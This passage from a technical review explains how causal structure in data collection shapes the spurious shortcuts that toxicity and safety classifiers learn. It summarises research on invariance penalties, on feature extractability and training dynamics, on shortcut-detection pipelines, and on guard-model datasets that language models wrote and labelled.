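The path rules explain these results. With confounding, the path from content to dialect is content → label ← confounder → dialect. The label is a collider, so this path is open only among posts with the same label. If the label comes before the text, the path is content ← label ← confounder → dialect, and holding the label constant blocks it. With selection, the path is content → label → inclusion ← dialect. Inclusion in the dataset opens this path, and holding the label constant closes it. The result for selection also requires the purely spurious condition, because if dialect influenced the label through the text, holding the label constant would open a different path.

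The worked example shows what goes wrong when a developer uses the wrong signature. Imagine a perfect filter, which flags exactly the posts that are truly harmful. It would flag these shares of the dataset:

| Posts | Graph A, dialect 1 | Graph A, dialect 2 | Graph B, dialect 1 | Graph B, dialect 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 10% | 27% | 13.5% |
| Recorded as harmful | 33% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
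| Recorded as harmless | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |

In graph A, the perfect filter has equal rates overall but unequal rates within each label. Requiring equal rates within each label would therefore penalise the perfect filter but not one that copied the annotators' mistakes. In graph B, requiring equal rates overall would penalise the perfect filter.

These two requirements correspond to familiar definitions of fairness, which generally conflict. Equal rates overall is demographic parity, and equal rates within each label is equalized odds. Veitch and colleagues suggest that one could treat counterfactual invariance as the basic aim and use the causal structure to choose between the two definitions, but they leave open whether that would be ethically sound.

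To enforce a signature, a developer adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · penalty

The overall penalty measures how far the distribution of the filter's outputs differs between the two values of the attribute. The within-label penalty makes the same comparison separately for each label and adds the results. Veitch and colleagues measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between distributions. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

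They also prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant filter with the lowest loss on the training data is also the best invariant filter on new data. This applies to shifts that change only the confounding or selection and leave the overall share of each label the same. If the label influences the text, the graph alone guarantees the result. If the text influences the label, the association must be purely spurious, and with confounding, the effects of content and confounder on the label must also be additive. Graph A is outside this guarantee because annotators react to dialect. A filter that ignores dialect there should judge harm more accurately but match the recorded labels less often.

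The theory also assumes that the parts of a post's content that dialect doesn't influence are unrelated to dialect in the data. Suppose a community with its own dialect posts more threats. A good filter would flag more of its posts, and a penalty for unequal rates would push the filter to miss some of those threats or to flag harmless posts from other communities. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards too much information in such cases. The signatures also don't cover text-to-label data with both confounding and selection, which is probably the usual situation for posts that researchers find by keyword search.

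### Why passing the test is not enough

A filter can satisfy the right signature without being invariant, because the signatures concern proportions of posts and invariance concerns individual posts. For example, a filter that flags 10% of posts in each dialect has an overall penalty of zero. But if it flags entirely different posts when the dialect changes, rewriting every post in the other dialect would change the verdict on 20% of them. Veitch and colleagues mention other gaps: the training data may lack some values of the attribute, or the graph may omit a common cause of the attribute and the text.

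Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that, in general, no set of independence conditions puts any lower limit on how invariant a filter is. In the simplest case they analyse, a binary attribute influences a binary output and there are no other variables. If the output is "harmful" with probability p for both values of the attribute, the share of cases in which changing the attribute leaves the output unchanged can be anywhere from |1 − 2p| to 1. At p = 0.5, the data are consistent both with a filter that never changes its verdict when the attribute changes and with one that always does.

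Fawkes and Evans also show that if all variables are discrete, then in almost all causal models an invariant filter can use only variables that the attribute doesn't influence. If the attribute influences everything in the input, as dialect can, the filter must give every input the same score, which makes it useless. Language may be an exception, because "almost all" refers to models with arbitrary probabilities and language has more structure than that. For example, the same threat can appear in two dialects, and a filter that recovered its meaning from either version could give both the same score. Fawkes and Evans leave open how common such exceptions are.

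They also extend the original theory by deriving the signatures for more general graphs and with fewer technical assumptions. The dispute is therefore about the reverse inference, that a classifier which satisfies a signature is invariant.

### Does the matching penalty work in practice?

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on BERT, a 2018 language model that developers can train to classify text. In the first experiment, they added an artificial cue to Amazon clothing reviews by altering common words, such as replacing "the" with "thexxxxx". The label was the review's score. Reviewers write the text to explain the score, so the label influences the text and the within-label penalty should be the right one. The researchers arranged the data so that the cue and the label agreed in only 30% of reviews, then switched the cue in each review and checked whether the prediction changed. It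 changed in 1.4% of reviews with the within-label penalty and in 2.8% at best with the overall penalty. Making the overall penalty strong enough to help also reduced accuracy.

Two further experiments used the sentiment of real reviews as the attribute. One model predicted whether readers found a review helpful, so the text influenced the label. The other predicted whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, so the label influenced the text, since the type of product shapes what people write. The researchers created the association between sentiment and label by setting different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews in the helpfulness task, and by selecting a subset of reviews in the product-tag task. To test the models, they swapped positive and negative adjectives. In both tasks, the matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swap. The overall penalty made the product-tag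 model more sensitive than it was with no penalty.

The matching penalties also helped when the association between sentiment and label changed. The two agreed in 30% of the training reviews and in up to 80% of the test reviews. Without a penalty, the helpfulness model did worse than chance when agreement reached 80%. Models with the matching penalty did much better under this change, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

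The last test used an association that the researchers had not created. The MNLI dataset labels whether a second sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral towards a first. Crowdworkers received the first sentence and a label, then wrote a second sentence to fit. Many wrote contradictions by adding a word such as "not". Because the label came before the second sentence, Veitch and colleagues predicted that the within-label penalty would work better than the overall penalty. The within-label penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and only slightly lowered overall accuracy, while the overall penalty did not improve on standard training. But too strong a penalty made the model give the same answer to every input, which reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

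The causal structure predicted which penalty should work before the researchers compared them, but it did not predict which cue a model would learn. Both cues were already known, because the researchers had planted one in the review data and earlier work had found the negation shortcut in MNLI. The experiments make Fawkes and Evans's objection less serious in practice. Satisfying a signature guarantees nothing about individual texts, but enforcing the right one made these models less sensitive to the attribute. This is probably because training rarely produces filters whose changes of verdict cancel out.

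### Which way does the arrow run in harm data?

To choose a penalty, a developer has to know whether the text or the label came first. In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) suggest that whichever came first is usually the cause, provided that someone produced the other from it. In their example of data about people's intentions, the label influences the text if writers state their intention before writing, but the text influences the label if other people read it and guess the intention.

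The same distinction applies to harm data. When annotators read posts from a platform and mark some as harmful, the text influences the recorded label, but the label influences the text if a researcher asks a person for a hateful post, or a language model for a harmful request, and stores the instruction as the label. Eisenstein notes that the direction is often debatable because a writer may have had the label in mind. A hostile person intends to be hostile before writing, but an annotator sees only the post, so the arrow still runs from the text to the recorded label.

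The signatures then imply different penalties:

| How developers obtained the data | Penalty to use |
|---|---|
| Annotators labelled existing posts; the attribute and label share a cause | Overall |
| Annotators labelled existing posts; only selection links the attribute to the label | Within-label |
| People or models wrote text to fit a label | Within-label |

If a dataset contains both posts that annotators labelled and posts that people wrote to order, a single penalty over the whole set will be wrong for part of it. If annotators also reread the written-to-order posts and researchers keep only those whose labels the annotators confirm, the dataset has selection as well. Jin and colleagues recommend recording the causal direction of each example at collection, which would let developers treat labelled and written-to-order posts differently. *Causality for Natural Language Processing*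 (2025) repeats the advice.

Causal direction should also affect how much a developer gains from adding unlabelled text. Jin and colleagues start from the principle that how a cause is produced carries no information about how it produces its effect. If annotators label existing posts, more unlabelled posts should help little, because they contain information about what people write but not about how annotators judge it. If writers produce text to fit a label, the texts may form groups that correspond to the labels, and unlabelled examples can help to find those groups. Jin and colleagues compared these expectations with more than 100 published results on learning from unlabelled text, across many language tasks, and found the results consistent with them. They did not forecast new results or study shortcuts.

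### Four kinds of link, and no single remedy

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extend this approach to datasets with several attributes. For data in which the relevant content influences the label, they distinguish four ways an attribute can relate to that label. The last column gives the condition that the relevant content satisfies. A model using only this content would therefore satisfy it too.

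| Link | Example | Independence condition |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: the attribute is unrelated to the label | Hospitals stain tissue samples differently | Both overall and within each label |
| Causal: the label influences the attribute | Writers add "not" to create a contradiction | Within each label |
| Confounded: something else influences both | Satellite images over-represent some regions and some types of land use | Overall |
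| Selected: both affect inclusion | A dataset includes only films with many reviews | Within each label |

Kaur and colleagues prove that whatever fixed independence condition a training method enforces, the relevant content itself violates it for at least one of the four kinds of link. Overall independence fails for causal and selected attributes, and independence within each label fails for confounded ones. They also prove that if a model violates a condition that the relevant content satisfies, its average loss will change when the association between attribute and label changes. A method with one fixed condition must therefore fail on some dataset, even if there is only one attribute. If the label influences the content, rather than the reverse, the condition for confounded attributes becomes independence within each label, which agrees with Veitch and colleagues.

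They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, using two classes. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of the images from one training source and 80% from the other, but in only 10% of the test images. Rotation differed between sources but was unrelated to the label. The researchers flipped 25% of the labels, so the best possible accuracy was 75%.

| Method | Colour shift | Rotation shift | Both |
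|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| Equal outputs across sources | 29.7% | 62.2% | 24.1% |
| Equal outputs across sources, within each label | 29.4% | 62.3% | 32.2% |
| A condition chosen for each attribute | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the method in the last row also received the colour of each training image, while the others received only its source. All the methods could also use validation data resembling the test set, which a developer may not have. A test on photographs of toys isolates the effect of the condition better, because the researchers varied only the condition they enforced on lighting, which was linked to the type of toy. Accuracy was 72.7% with overall independence, 79.7% with independence within each label, and 85.4% with independence within each label and source, the condition that follows from the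 graph. With one wrong condition, accuracy fell below 40% as the penalty grew.

A statistical test can show whether an attribute is associated with the label, but it is harder to tell whether the link is causal, confounded or selected. Kaur and colleagues give tests that do so when all the attributes are known, those associated with the label all have the same kind of link, and the relevant content has the same distribution in every source. If the content differs between sources, observed data can't identify the kind of link, so someone has to specify it. Harm datasets usually have this problem, since abuse on Wikipedia's discussion pages is unlikely to resemble abuse in tweets about football. The people who collected the data may be the only ones who know which kind of link is present.

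Even then, their classification can be debatable. Kaur and colleagues class the demographic attributes in CivilComments as confounded because biases could link them to toxicity, but don't test this. In graph A, an attribute influences the label, which none of their four kinds allows. Their method is designed to find the causes of the label, so if annotators react to dialect, it would treat dialect as legitimate content. The developer would first have to correct the labels or decide explicitly that dialect should have no effect.

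### Attributes that partly matter

Dialect is a fairly easy case because it doesn't make a post harmful. Topic is harder because it can change whether the same words are harmful. "They should all be put down" is harmless in a discussion of dogs with a fatal disease but hateful in one about refugees. A filter that was fully invariant to topic would have to treat the two posts alike.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes this difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if someone replaced a feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example that lacks it and has a different label would change the label to the one being studied. Both are low for a director's name in a film review. A negation is often necessary but rarely sufficient, because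 its effect depends on the rest of the sentence. "Kill" is similar in harm data. Replacing it in "I will kill you" can make the sentence harmless, but adding it to a post about a frozen computer doesn't make the post a threat.

Joshi and colleagues argue that such necessary features are more common in language tasks, and that the main results of Veitch and colleagues assume irrelevant ones. They compared the two kinds on MNLI, using RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT. The irrelevant feature was a "!!" added to some examples, and the necessary feature was the number of words the two sentences shared. They balanced the labels, trained the model on examples with one value of a feature, and tested it on examples with the other. Performance hardly changed when the feature was the "!!". But a model trained on pairs with many shared words did badly on pairs with few, even though the amount of overlap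 had not predicted the label in training. This is probably because the two groups require different knowledge, such as recognising synonyms in one and knowing facts about the world in the other.

Erasing a necessary feature did more damage. Joshi and colleagues used a method that repeatedly removes whatever lets a simple classifier detect the feature in the model's internal representation. Removing the punctuation barely affected accuracy on the main task, while removing word overlap reduced it substantially. By analogy, a developer who balances harmful and harmless posts on each topic shouldn't expect the filter to work equally well on all topics, and one who erases topic from the model's representation should expect the filter to miss some harmful posts.

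Necessary features are also harder to test than irrelevant ones. Testers can change an irrelevant feature and check that the prediction stays the same. Changing a necessary feature should sometimes change the prediction, so testers have to hold it fixed and vary its context, which introduces new difficulties. For example, on pairs that share many words but whose second sentence doesn't follow from the first, RoBERTa was right 93.6% of the time in MNLI and 56.2% of the time in a special test set with more difficult grammar. Word overlap was high in both cases, so relying on it can't by itself explain the lower accuracy.

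Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, try to keep a feature's legitimate effect on the label and remove only the excess correlation. They estimate how much a word changes the recorded label when the rest of the text stays the same, then train the model to match that effect. In a CivilComments sample where 50% would mean no correlation, 58% of the comments containing "guys" were labeled toxic, but the word's estimated effect was only 0.1 percentage points, so the correlation apparently came from the surrounding text. In a version of the data with an exaggerated link between "kill" and toxicity, a model trained to match the estimated effect was 79.7% accurate, compared with 78.9% for one trained to give the word no effect. But the matched model labeled only about 10% of the harmless comments containing "kill" as non-toxic.

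*Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) applies the same idea to several attributes at once. It shows that a developer can determine an attribute's effect on the label if annotators based the label only on the text and the developer knows how the text would change with the attribute. The estimates will still contain errors, but in a simplified linear model they only need to rank the attributes' effects correctly. The developer therefore doesn't have to sort every attribute into relevant or irrelevant.

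Both methods estimate effects on the recorded label, which may differ from effects on harm. Bansal and Sharma estimate that the word "gay" raises the chance of a toxic label by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 15 for "racist", and they suspect annotator bias. A filter trained to match that effect would reproduce the bias. They therefore let developers set a word's effect to zero if the developers judge that the word should make no difference. However, a zero effect would also be wrong for posts that use "gay" as an insult.

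## Which of the available shortcuts will a trained model use?

A developer who picks a penalty from a causal graph must already know which attribute to worry about. The graph can supply candidates, because it implies which cues will be associated with the recorded label, but there are usually many. In a moderation dataset, dialect, topic, identity terms, swearing and the habits of prolific authors may all predict the label. The model's architecture, its pretraining (earlier training on large amounts of general text) and how developers then train it on the labelled posts also affect which of these cues it will use.

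### Even an ideal classifier uses the shortcut

Suppose that half the posts in a dataset have a harmful label and that a model can detect two cues. The content cue, which is the model's reading of what a post means, matches the label 85% of the time. The dialect cue matches it 75% of the time. Among posts with the same label, whether one cue is right has no bearing on whether the other is. The best classifier then gives each cue a weight equal to its log-odds of being right:

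content: ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73

dialect: ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10

It adds a cue's weight when the cue points to harm and subtracts it when the cue points the other way. The function σ from the Bradley–Terry model turns the total into a probability.

| Content cue | Dialect cue | Total | Probability of a harmful label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | 2.83 | 94% |
| Harmful | Harmless | 0.64 | 65% |
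| Harmless | Harmful | −0.64 | 35% |
| Harmless | Harmless | −2.83 | 6% |

A classifier that used only content would always be 85% confident. If it also uses dialect, its confidence in the label indicated by content falls to about 65% when the two cues conflict. Training produces this behavior because using both cues lowers the average cross-entropy from 0.42 to 0.35.

When content and dialect conflict, the classifier predicts the label that content suggests, so at a threshold of 50% it is right 85% of the time with or without dialect. A developer who tracks only accuracy would therefore miss the shortcut. But if a cautious platform flagged everything above 30%, it would flag every post with harmless-looking content in one dialect and none in the other. And if the platform moved to a community where dialect was unrelated to the label, the classifier's loss would rise to 0.50, worse than if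 it had never used dialect.

The 85% figure depends partly on the model. A weaker model that reads content correctly only 70% of the time has a content weight of 0.85, so it follows dialect whenever dialect and content conflict, even though the dataset and its causal graph have not changed.

### Some features are easier to extract than others

Trained models often rely on shortcuts even when another feature predicts the label perfectly, partly because some features are easier to extract from a text than others.

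In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to predict which features a model relies on from how easily it can extract them. They built tasks with a true feature that always determined the label and a shortcut that accompanied it in training. They then added counterexamples, in which the shortcut appeared without the true feature, and recorded how many a model needed before it used the true feature alone. They measured ease of extraction as the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's values with the help of a classifier that is learning to detect the feature. An easy feature needs few bits because the classifier soon predicts it well.

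In one set of tasks, the inputs were sequences of ten numbers and the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the true feature was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect, the model made no errors once counterexamples were 0.1% of the training data. In another task, the true feature was whether the first and last numbers matched. This feature took about 398,000 bits to transmit, compared with 370 for the shortcut, and the model kept making errors even when counterexamples were a large part of the data.

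The researchers repeated the test with five language models on 20 datasets of artificial English sentences. The models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and a typical shortcut was that the grammatical ones began with certain words, such as "often". Models needed fewer counterexamples the easier the true feature was relative to the shortcut, with rank correlations ranging from −0.50 for GPT-2 to −0.82 for BERT. When the true feature was easier than the shortcut, models learned the right rule without any counterexamples.

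This comes closer to prediction than most work on shortcuts, because the researchers measured ease of extraction separately from the behaviour it was meant to explain. But they reported a correlation across tasks rather than forecasting individual results. They also note that they haven't shown that the relationship is causal, which would require making a feature easier to extract and checking whether reliance on it changes.

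Pretraining affects which features a model can learn easily. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) pretrained versions of RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words. The versions with little pretraining could represent grammatical features, but still relied on surface cues when both predicted the label. So even if a model can detect harmful content, it may not use that content to classify a text. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same kind of bias in language models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. None of these experiments involved safety classifiers, but a developer could run the same measurement on one by comparing how easily a pretrained model learns to detect a dialect with how easily it learns to detect a threat.

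### Predictivity against availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied the predictivity of features (how reliably they indicate the label) independently of their availability (how easily a model can extract them). They generated data with two features and made one more available by multiplying its values by a constant. They then compared each trained network with the best possible classifier for the same data, and counted reliance on a feature as bias only when it exceeded that classifier's reliance.

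When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but its values were 64 times as large, networks still over-relied on it, and deeper networks did so to a greater extent. Linear models showed little of this bias.

Hermann and colleagues derived that, in a simplified two-layer network, the feature with the larger product a × μ has more influence, where a is the feature's availability and μ rises with its predictivity. In the two-cue example, μ is 1.04 for content, which is right 85% of the time, and 0.67 for dialect, which is right 75% of the time. Dialect would therefore outweigh content once it was about 1.5 times as available. The derivation rests on several approximations, and there is no agreed unit for the availability of a dialect, so this figure only illustrates how availability and predictivity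 trade off.

Availability can easily become a circular explanation if it is inferred from the same behaviour it is meant to explain. In photographs of birds, image classifiers relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, and Hermann and colleagues concluded from this that the background must be more available. They then tested that conclusion by making the background smaller or removing its colour, and the classifiers became better at recognising birds in unusual surroundings.

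### Why training may never correct the shortcut

If a model trained with cross-entropy learns an easy shortcut first, the pressure to switch to the better feature fades as training continues. The correction that an example contributes to the model's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label, so it is 50 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. Once the shortcut has brought most examples to 0.99, they contribute almost nothing, and most of the remaining correction comes from the examples that the shortcut gets wrong. A model with enough parameters can fit those by memorising irrelevant details, without learning the better feature.

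*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can happen even in a linear classifier. Each example consisted of 300 numbers. One (the perfect feature) always equalled the label, another (the shortcut) agreed with it 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the rest were noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the classifier fitted them almost perfectly. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, the classifier's accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing, although the perfect feature was still present.

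Puli and colleagues explain the result by margins. An example's margin is the model's score, with the sign set so that positive means correct. Cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow, so on data that a linear rule can separate, training moves towards the classifier that brings every margin to at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. The enlarged shortcut gives the same margin as the perfect feature with a tenth of the weight, so the classifier can keep its weights small by using the shortcut for the 900 or so examples that it fits and noise for the others. They prove that the classifier will depend more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature if the exceptions are few enough, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise dimensions.

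This differs from simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple rules before complex ones. Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias describes only early training and doesn't explain why the network never switches to the better feature. In their example, both features are equally simple.

Their result seems to conflict with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear models are nearly unbiased. The likely reason for the difference is that Hermann and colleagues' data contained only the two features, so a linear model had no noise it could use to memorise exceptions. Real text has plenty of such noise, including names, typos and rare words.

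If margins cause the problem, changing the loss should help even with the same data. Puli and colleagues tried four losses that discourage large margins. On CivilComments, these raised worst-group accuracy from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9%, about the same as two methods that first guess the groups. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, changing only the learning rate and weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights during training, also moved worst-group accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The theory assumes that some feature determines the label perfectly, which is doubtful for toxicity labels. The improvement on CivilComments therefore shows that the loss matters, but not that margins are the whole explanation.

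More recent work suggests that they aren't. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses linear networks trained on clustered data. Under the paper's assumptions, the error associated with a feature shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is training time and λ is larger for features of larger clusters. If λ is ten times as large for the shortcut as for content, 63% of the error on content remains when only 1% of the error on the shortcut is left.

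The shortcut also keeps more influence after training. In the simplest case, with squared-error loss and clusters that point in unrelated directions, the final weight on a cluster's feature is

w = πm / (s + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero and s is the average variance within clusters. Take m = 1 and compare a cluster holding 45% of the data with one holding 5%. If s = 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05. If s = 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83. A common cue therefore dominates mainly when examples within a cluster vary a lot, as real posts do. Lim and colleagues show that this imbalance can persist even with a penalty on large margins. They checked the theory on image classifiers, using shortcuts that were already known.

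### The same data, different shortcuts

The UNMASK study (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) directly checks which cues in a dataset a model ends up using. It first gives a language model batches of training texts without their labels and asks for surface patterns. The language model writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. This produced 625 candidate patterns for the sentence-pair dataset MNLI and 1,695 for CivilComments.

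The researchers filtered each list down to ten patterns. A second language model checked whether the code matched its description, and faulty code was rewritten. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers tested each pattern's association with the labels on one part of the data and kept the pattern only if the association also held on another part. They merged patterns that tended to occur together and ranked the remaining ones by strength of association, frequency and precision. None of these steps involves the classifier under study, so the result is a list of candidate shortcuts, the kind of list a causal graph should also supply.

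The remaining steps tested whether the classifier relied on the cue. The researchers first looked at texts where the cue pointed to the wrong label and checked whether the classifier gave that label too often. They then had a language model edit the cue out while preserving the text's meaning. They used code to confirm that the cue was gone and another language model to check the meaning. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. A cue counted as confirmed if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label significantly and by more than three percentage points.

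| Training data | Cues confirmed in BERT | Cues confirmed in RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| SST-2 (film review sentiment) | 0 of 5 | not tested |
| IMDB (film review sentiment) | 0 of 8 | not tested |

The MNLI results were the same in three training runs of each model. The three cues that influenced only BERT all involved words such as "no" or "never". The two models have similar architectures, but RoBERTa had more pretraining. They therefore used different shortcuts even though they were trained on the same dataset, with the same causal graph.

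More pretraining didn't help with every cue. On HANS, a test set where shared words are a misleading guide to whether one sentence follows from another, BERT scored about 52% and RoBERTa about 74%. But on CivilComments, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, lower than BERT's 59.0%. So a developer can't assume that a stronger model that relies less on shared words will also rely less on identity terms.

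The ten cues for CivilComments included terms for six of the eight annotated identities, although the pipeline had no access to the identity labels. A simple ranking of words by association produced only insults. Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed cues to define groups and retrained the last layer of BERT on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy reached 71.8%, and RoBERTa reached 72.1% with all ten cues. Earlier work had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups.

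The confirmed cue with the largest effect on CivilComments was the presence of words like "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's toxicity score by 67 percentage points. But insults can make a comment toxic, so this cue isn't clearly a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the sentiment result to words like "excellent" expressing what the label measures, but the same is true of "idiot" in toxicity data, where the cue was confirmed. The editor also removed several cues at once by default, so the measured effects are upper limits for each cue. Under a stricter test that removed one cue at a time, nine of the ten cues were still confirmed in BERT.

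The "always" and "never" cue had the highest odds ratio but failed the test, and this result is also uncertain. Removing the cue lowered the probability of "contradiction" by an average of 7.4 points, about as much as removing some of the confirmed cues did. The cue occurred in only 1% of the contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to detect an effect.

UNMASK can find only cues that a short piece of code can detect, so it would miss topic and writing style, and probably most of what distinguishes a dialect. A causal graph could still include those cues if someone knew how the data was produced.

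### Generative classifiers

The classifiers discussed so far are discriminative: they estimate the probability of a label given a text. A generative classifier instead estimates how probable the text is under each label and picks the label that makes the text most probable. To build one, a developer puts a label marker in front of each training example and trains a language model to predict the words that follow. The model has to predict the whole text, so it keeps learning after it has found a shortcut.

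Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared the two kinds without pretraining either:

| Model trained on CivilComments | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard discriminative model | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Discriminative model with the generative model's architecture | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Generative model | 79.8% | 61.4% |

They also measured how gradients changed during training. In the discriminative model, the gradients from majority examples soon fell close to zero. In the generative model, majority and minority examples continued to produce gradients of about the same size as each other, and these grew slightly during training. Training the discriminative model to predict the text as well, without conditioning on the label, made no difference.

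The worst group improved, but average accuracy fell by more than ten points, and the approach doesn't always help. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, a generative classifier did better than a discriminative one when the true feature was very consistent but worse when it was noisy, as judgements of harm often are.

In *Generative vs Discriminative*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for text. On the same dataset, a generative GPT-2 had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at all three sizes they trained from scratch, and with pretraining it scored 32.8% against BERT's 44.8%. They also rewrote film reviews so that 90% of the positive ones were in Gen Z slang and 90% of the negative ones in Shakespearean English. When they broke this link between style and sentiment in the test data, the generative model's worst-group accuracy was close to zero, while BERT's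 was about 27%. In simulations with networks of nearly equal size, the discriminative network again did better.

The two teams' results may differ partly because they selected their models differently. Toxic comments are a minority in CivilComments, so a model that rarely flags anything can have high average accuracy and still fail on toxic comments about a particular group. Li and colleagues selected models by an accuracy measure that gives both labels equal weight, which favours models that flag more comments. Kasa and colleagues used a measure that gives the common label more weight, and their generative models had average accuracies of 88% to 90%. Two of their smallest models both had 88.6% average accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy, as expected from a model that calls every comment harmless, so these two may have failed to learn the task rather than learned a demographic shortcut.

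Kasa and colleagues also tested a hybrid that learns to predict the text followed by its label, then classifies in a single step. Two mid-sized versions reached worst-group accuracies of 52.9% and 54.0%, both higher than BERT's. The way a model turns text into a label therefore affects its accuracy on the worst group, but no one can yet predict which design will use a given shortcut less.

### Turning candidates into a ranking

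To rank the cues in a causal graph, a developer has to add facts about both the data and the learner:

| What to add | How to find it before training the classifier |
|---|---|
| How much the cue adds once content is known | Compare recorded labels across values of the cue among posts with similar content |
| How common the cue is, and how often it points to the wrong label | Count the posts with each combination of cue and label |
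| How easily the chosen pretrained model detects the cue, compared with harmful content | Train small test classifiers to detect each one and compare how fast they learn |
| How the loss, the training settings and the type of classifier affect reliance | Fix these choices in advance and run small trials with planted cues |

A cue should rank high if it is common, has few counterexamples, adds information beyond content and is easier to detect than content. The ranking would still be a forecast, because it requires training the small test classifiers but not looking at the safety filter's errors.

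These criteria fit the UNMASK results reasonably well. Identity terms are frequent in CivilComments and detectable from single words, and both models relied on them. The "always" and "never" cue is rare and requires comparing two sentences, and it failed the test in both models. But this comparison came after the results were known, and there is no tested formula for combining the criteria. Hermann and colleagues' product of availability and predictivity comes from an idealised network, and Lovering and colleagues' ratio covers only one shortcut at a time.

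A ranking also applies only to one model and training procedure. A developer who replaces BERT with RoBERTa can keep the causal graph but has to measure ease of extraction again.

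## What shortcuts arise when language models write and label the data?

Many recent guard models learn largely from text that other language models wrote, translated or labelled. Their developers choose how to produce each part of the data and often publish those choices, so drawing a causal graph of such a dataset takes less guesswork than drawing one for tweets labelled by crowdworkers.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a pipeline that produced much of a dataset of 1.19 million examples. The developers gave a language model sample prompts for each category of harm and had it write more, often around a keyword such as "bomb" or "TNT". They used base models to write unsafe responses, because models with safety training rarely write them. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, and a translation model put the examples into 15 more languages.

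Other developers combine these steps differently. *DT-Guard* (2026) used the language model GLM-5.1 to relabel 1.9 million examples from six areas of safety research. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) used large models to write responses to prompts that lacked them, then to rewrite those responses to be helpful and harmless. *GLiGuard* (2026) kept human labels for safety but used GPT-4.1 to add the type of harm.

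### A graph of a synthetic dataset

| Arrow | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| instruction → text | Developers ask for a certain category, keyword or intent |
| instruction → recorded label | Developers store what they asked for as the label |
| instruction → generating model | Developers pick a model without safety training to write harmful text |
| generating model → text | Each model has its own style |
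| refusal habits → text | Models with safety training decline harmful requests |
| refusal habits → inclusion | Examples that a model refuses to write or translate drop out |
| text → labelling model's verdict → recorded label | A model reads the text and judges it |
| labelling model's verdict → inclusion | Developers keep examples on which two labels agree |

The instruction influences both the text and the label, so anything besides harm that it adds to harmful text could become a shortcut. Qwen3Guard's developers tried to prevent this by writing pairs with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". The pair stops "make" from predicting the label. But it also adds an unsafe prompt containing "bomb" and no safe prompt containing it, which makes "bomb" a slightly better predictor.

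If developers choose which model writes an example based on its intended label, writing style will predict the label too. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a filter for Taiwanese users, started with data from two sources. Only 48 of 930 prompts from the first were unsafe, compared with 621 of 1,589 posts from the second, an online forum, so a filter could have learned to recognise the forum instead of harm. The developers therefore used a "decensored" model to rewrite the 882 safe prompts from the first source as unsafe ones, and people checked the results and kept only those that were unsafe. This weakens the link between the forum and harm, but every example from the decensored model is unsafe, so its style may become a new cue.

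A labelling model takes the place of the annotators, and its biases matter more if other models share them. Suppose a dataset's original annotators wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless posts in a dialect, and a labelling model also flags 20%. If their mistakes are independent, keeping only the posts on which they agree reduces the share of wrong labels to 5.9% (0.04/0.68). If they mislabel the same posts, the share stays at 20%. DT-Guard's developers kept examples directly when GLM-5.1's label matched the original one. This step removes scattered errors but keeps any bias that GLM-5.1 shares with the annotators.

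### Translating only the harmful examples

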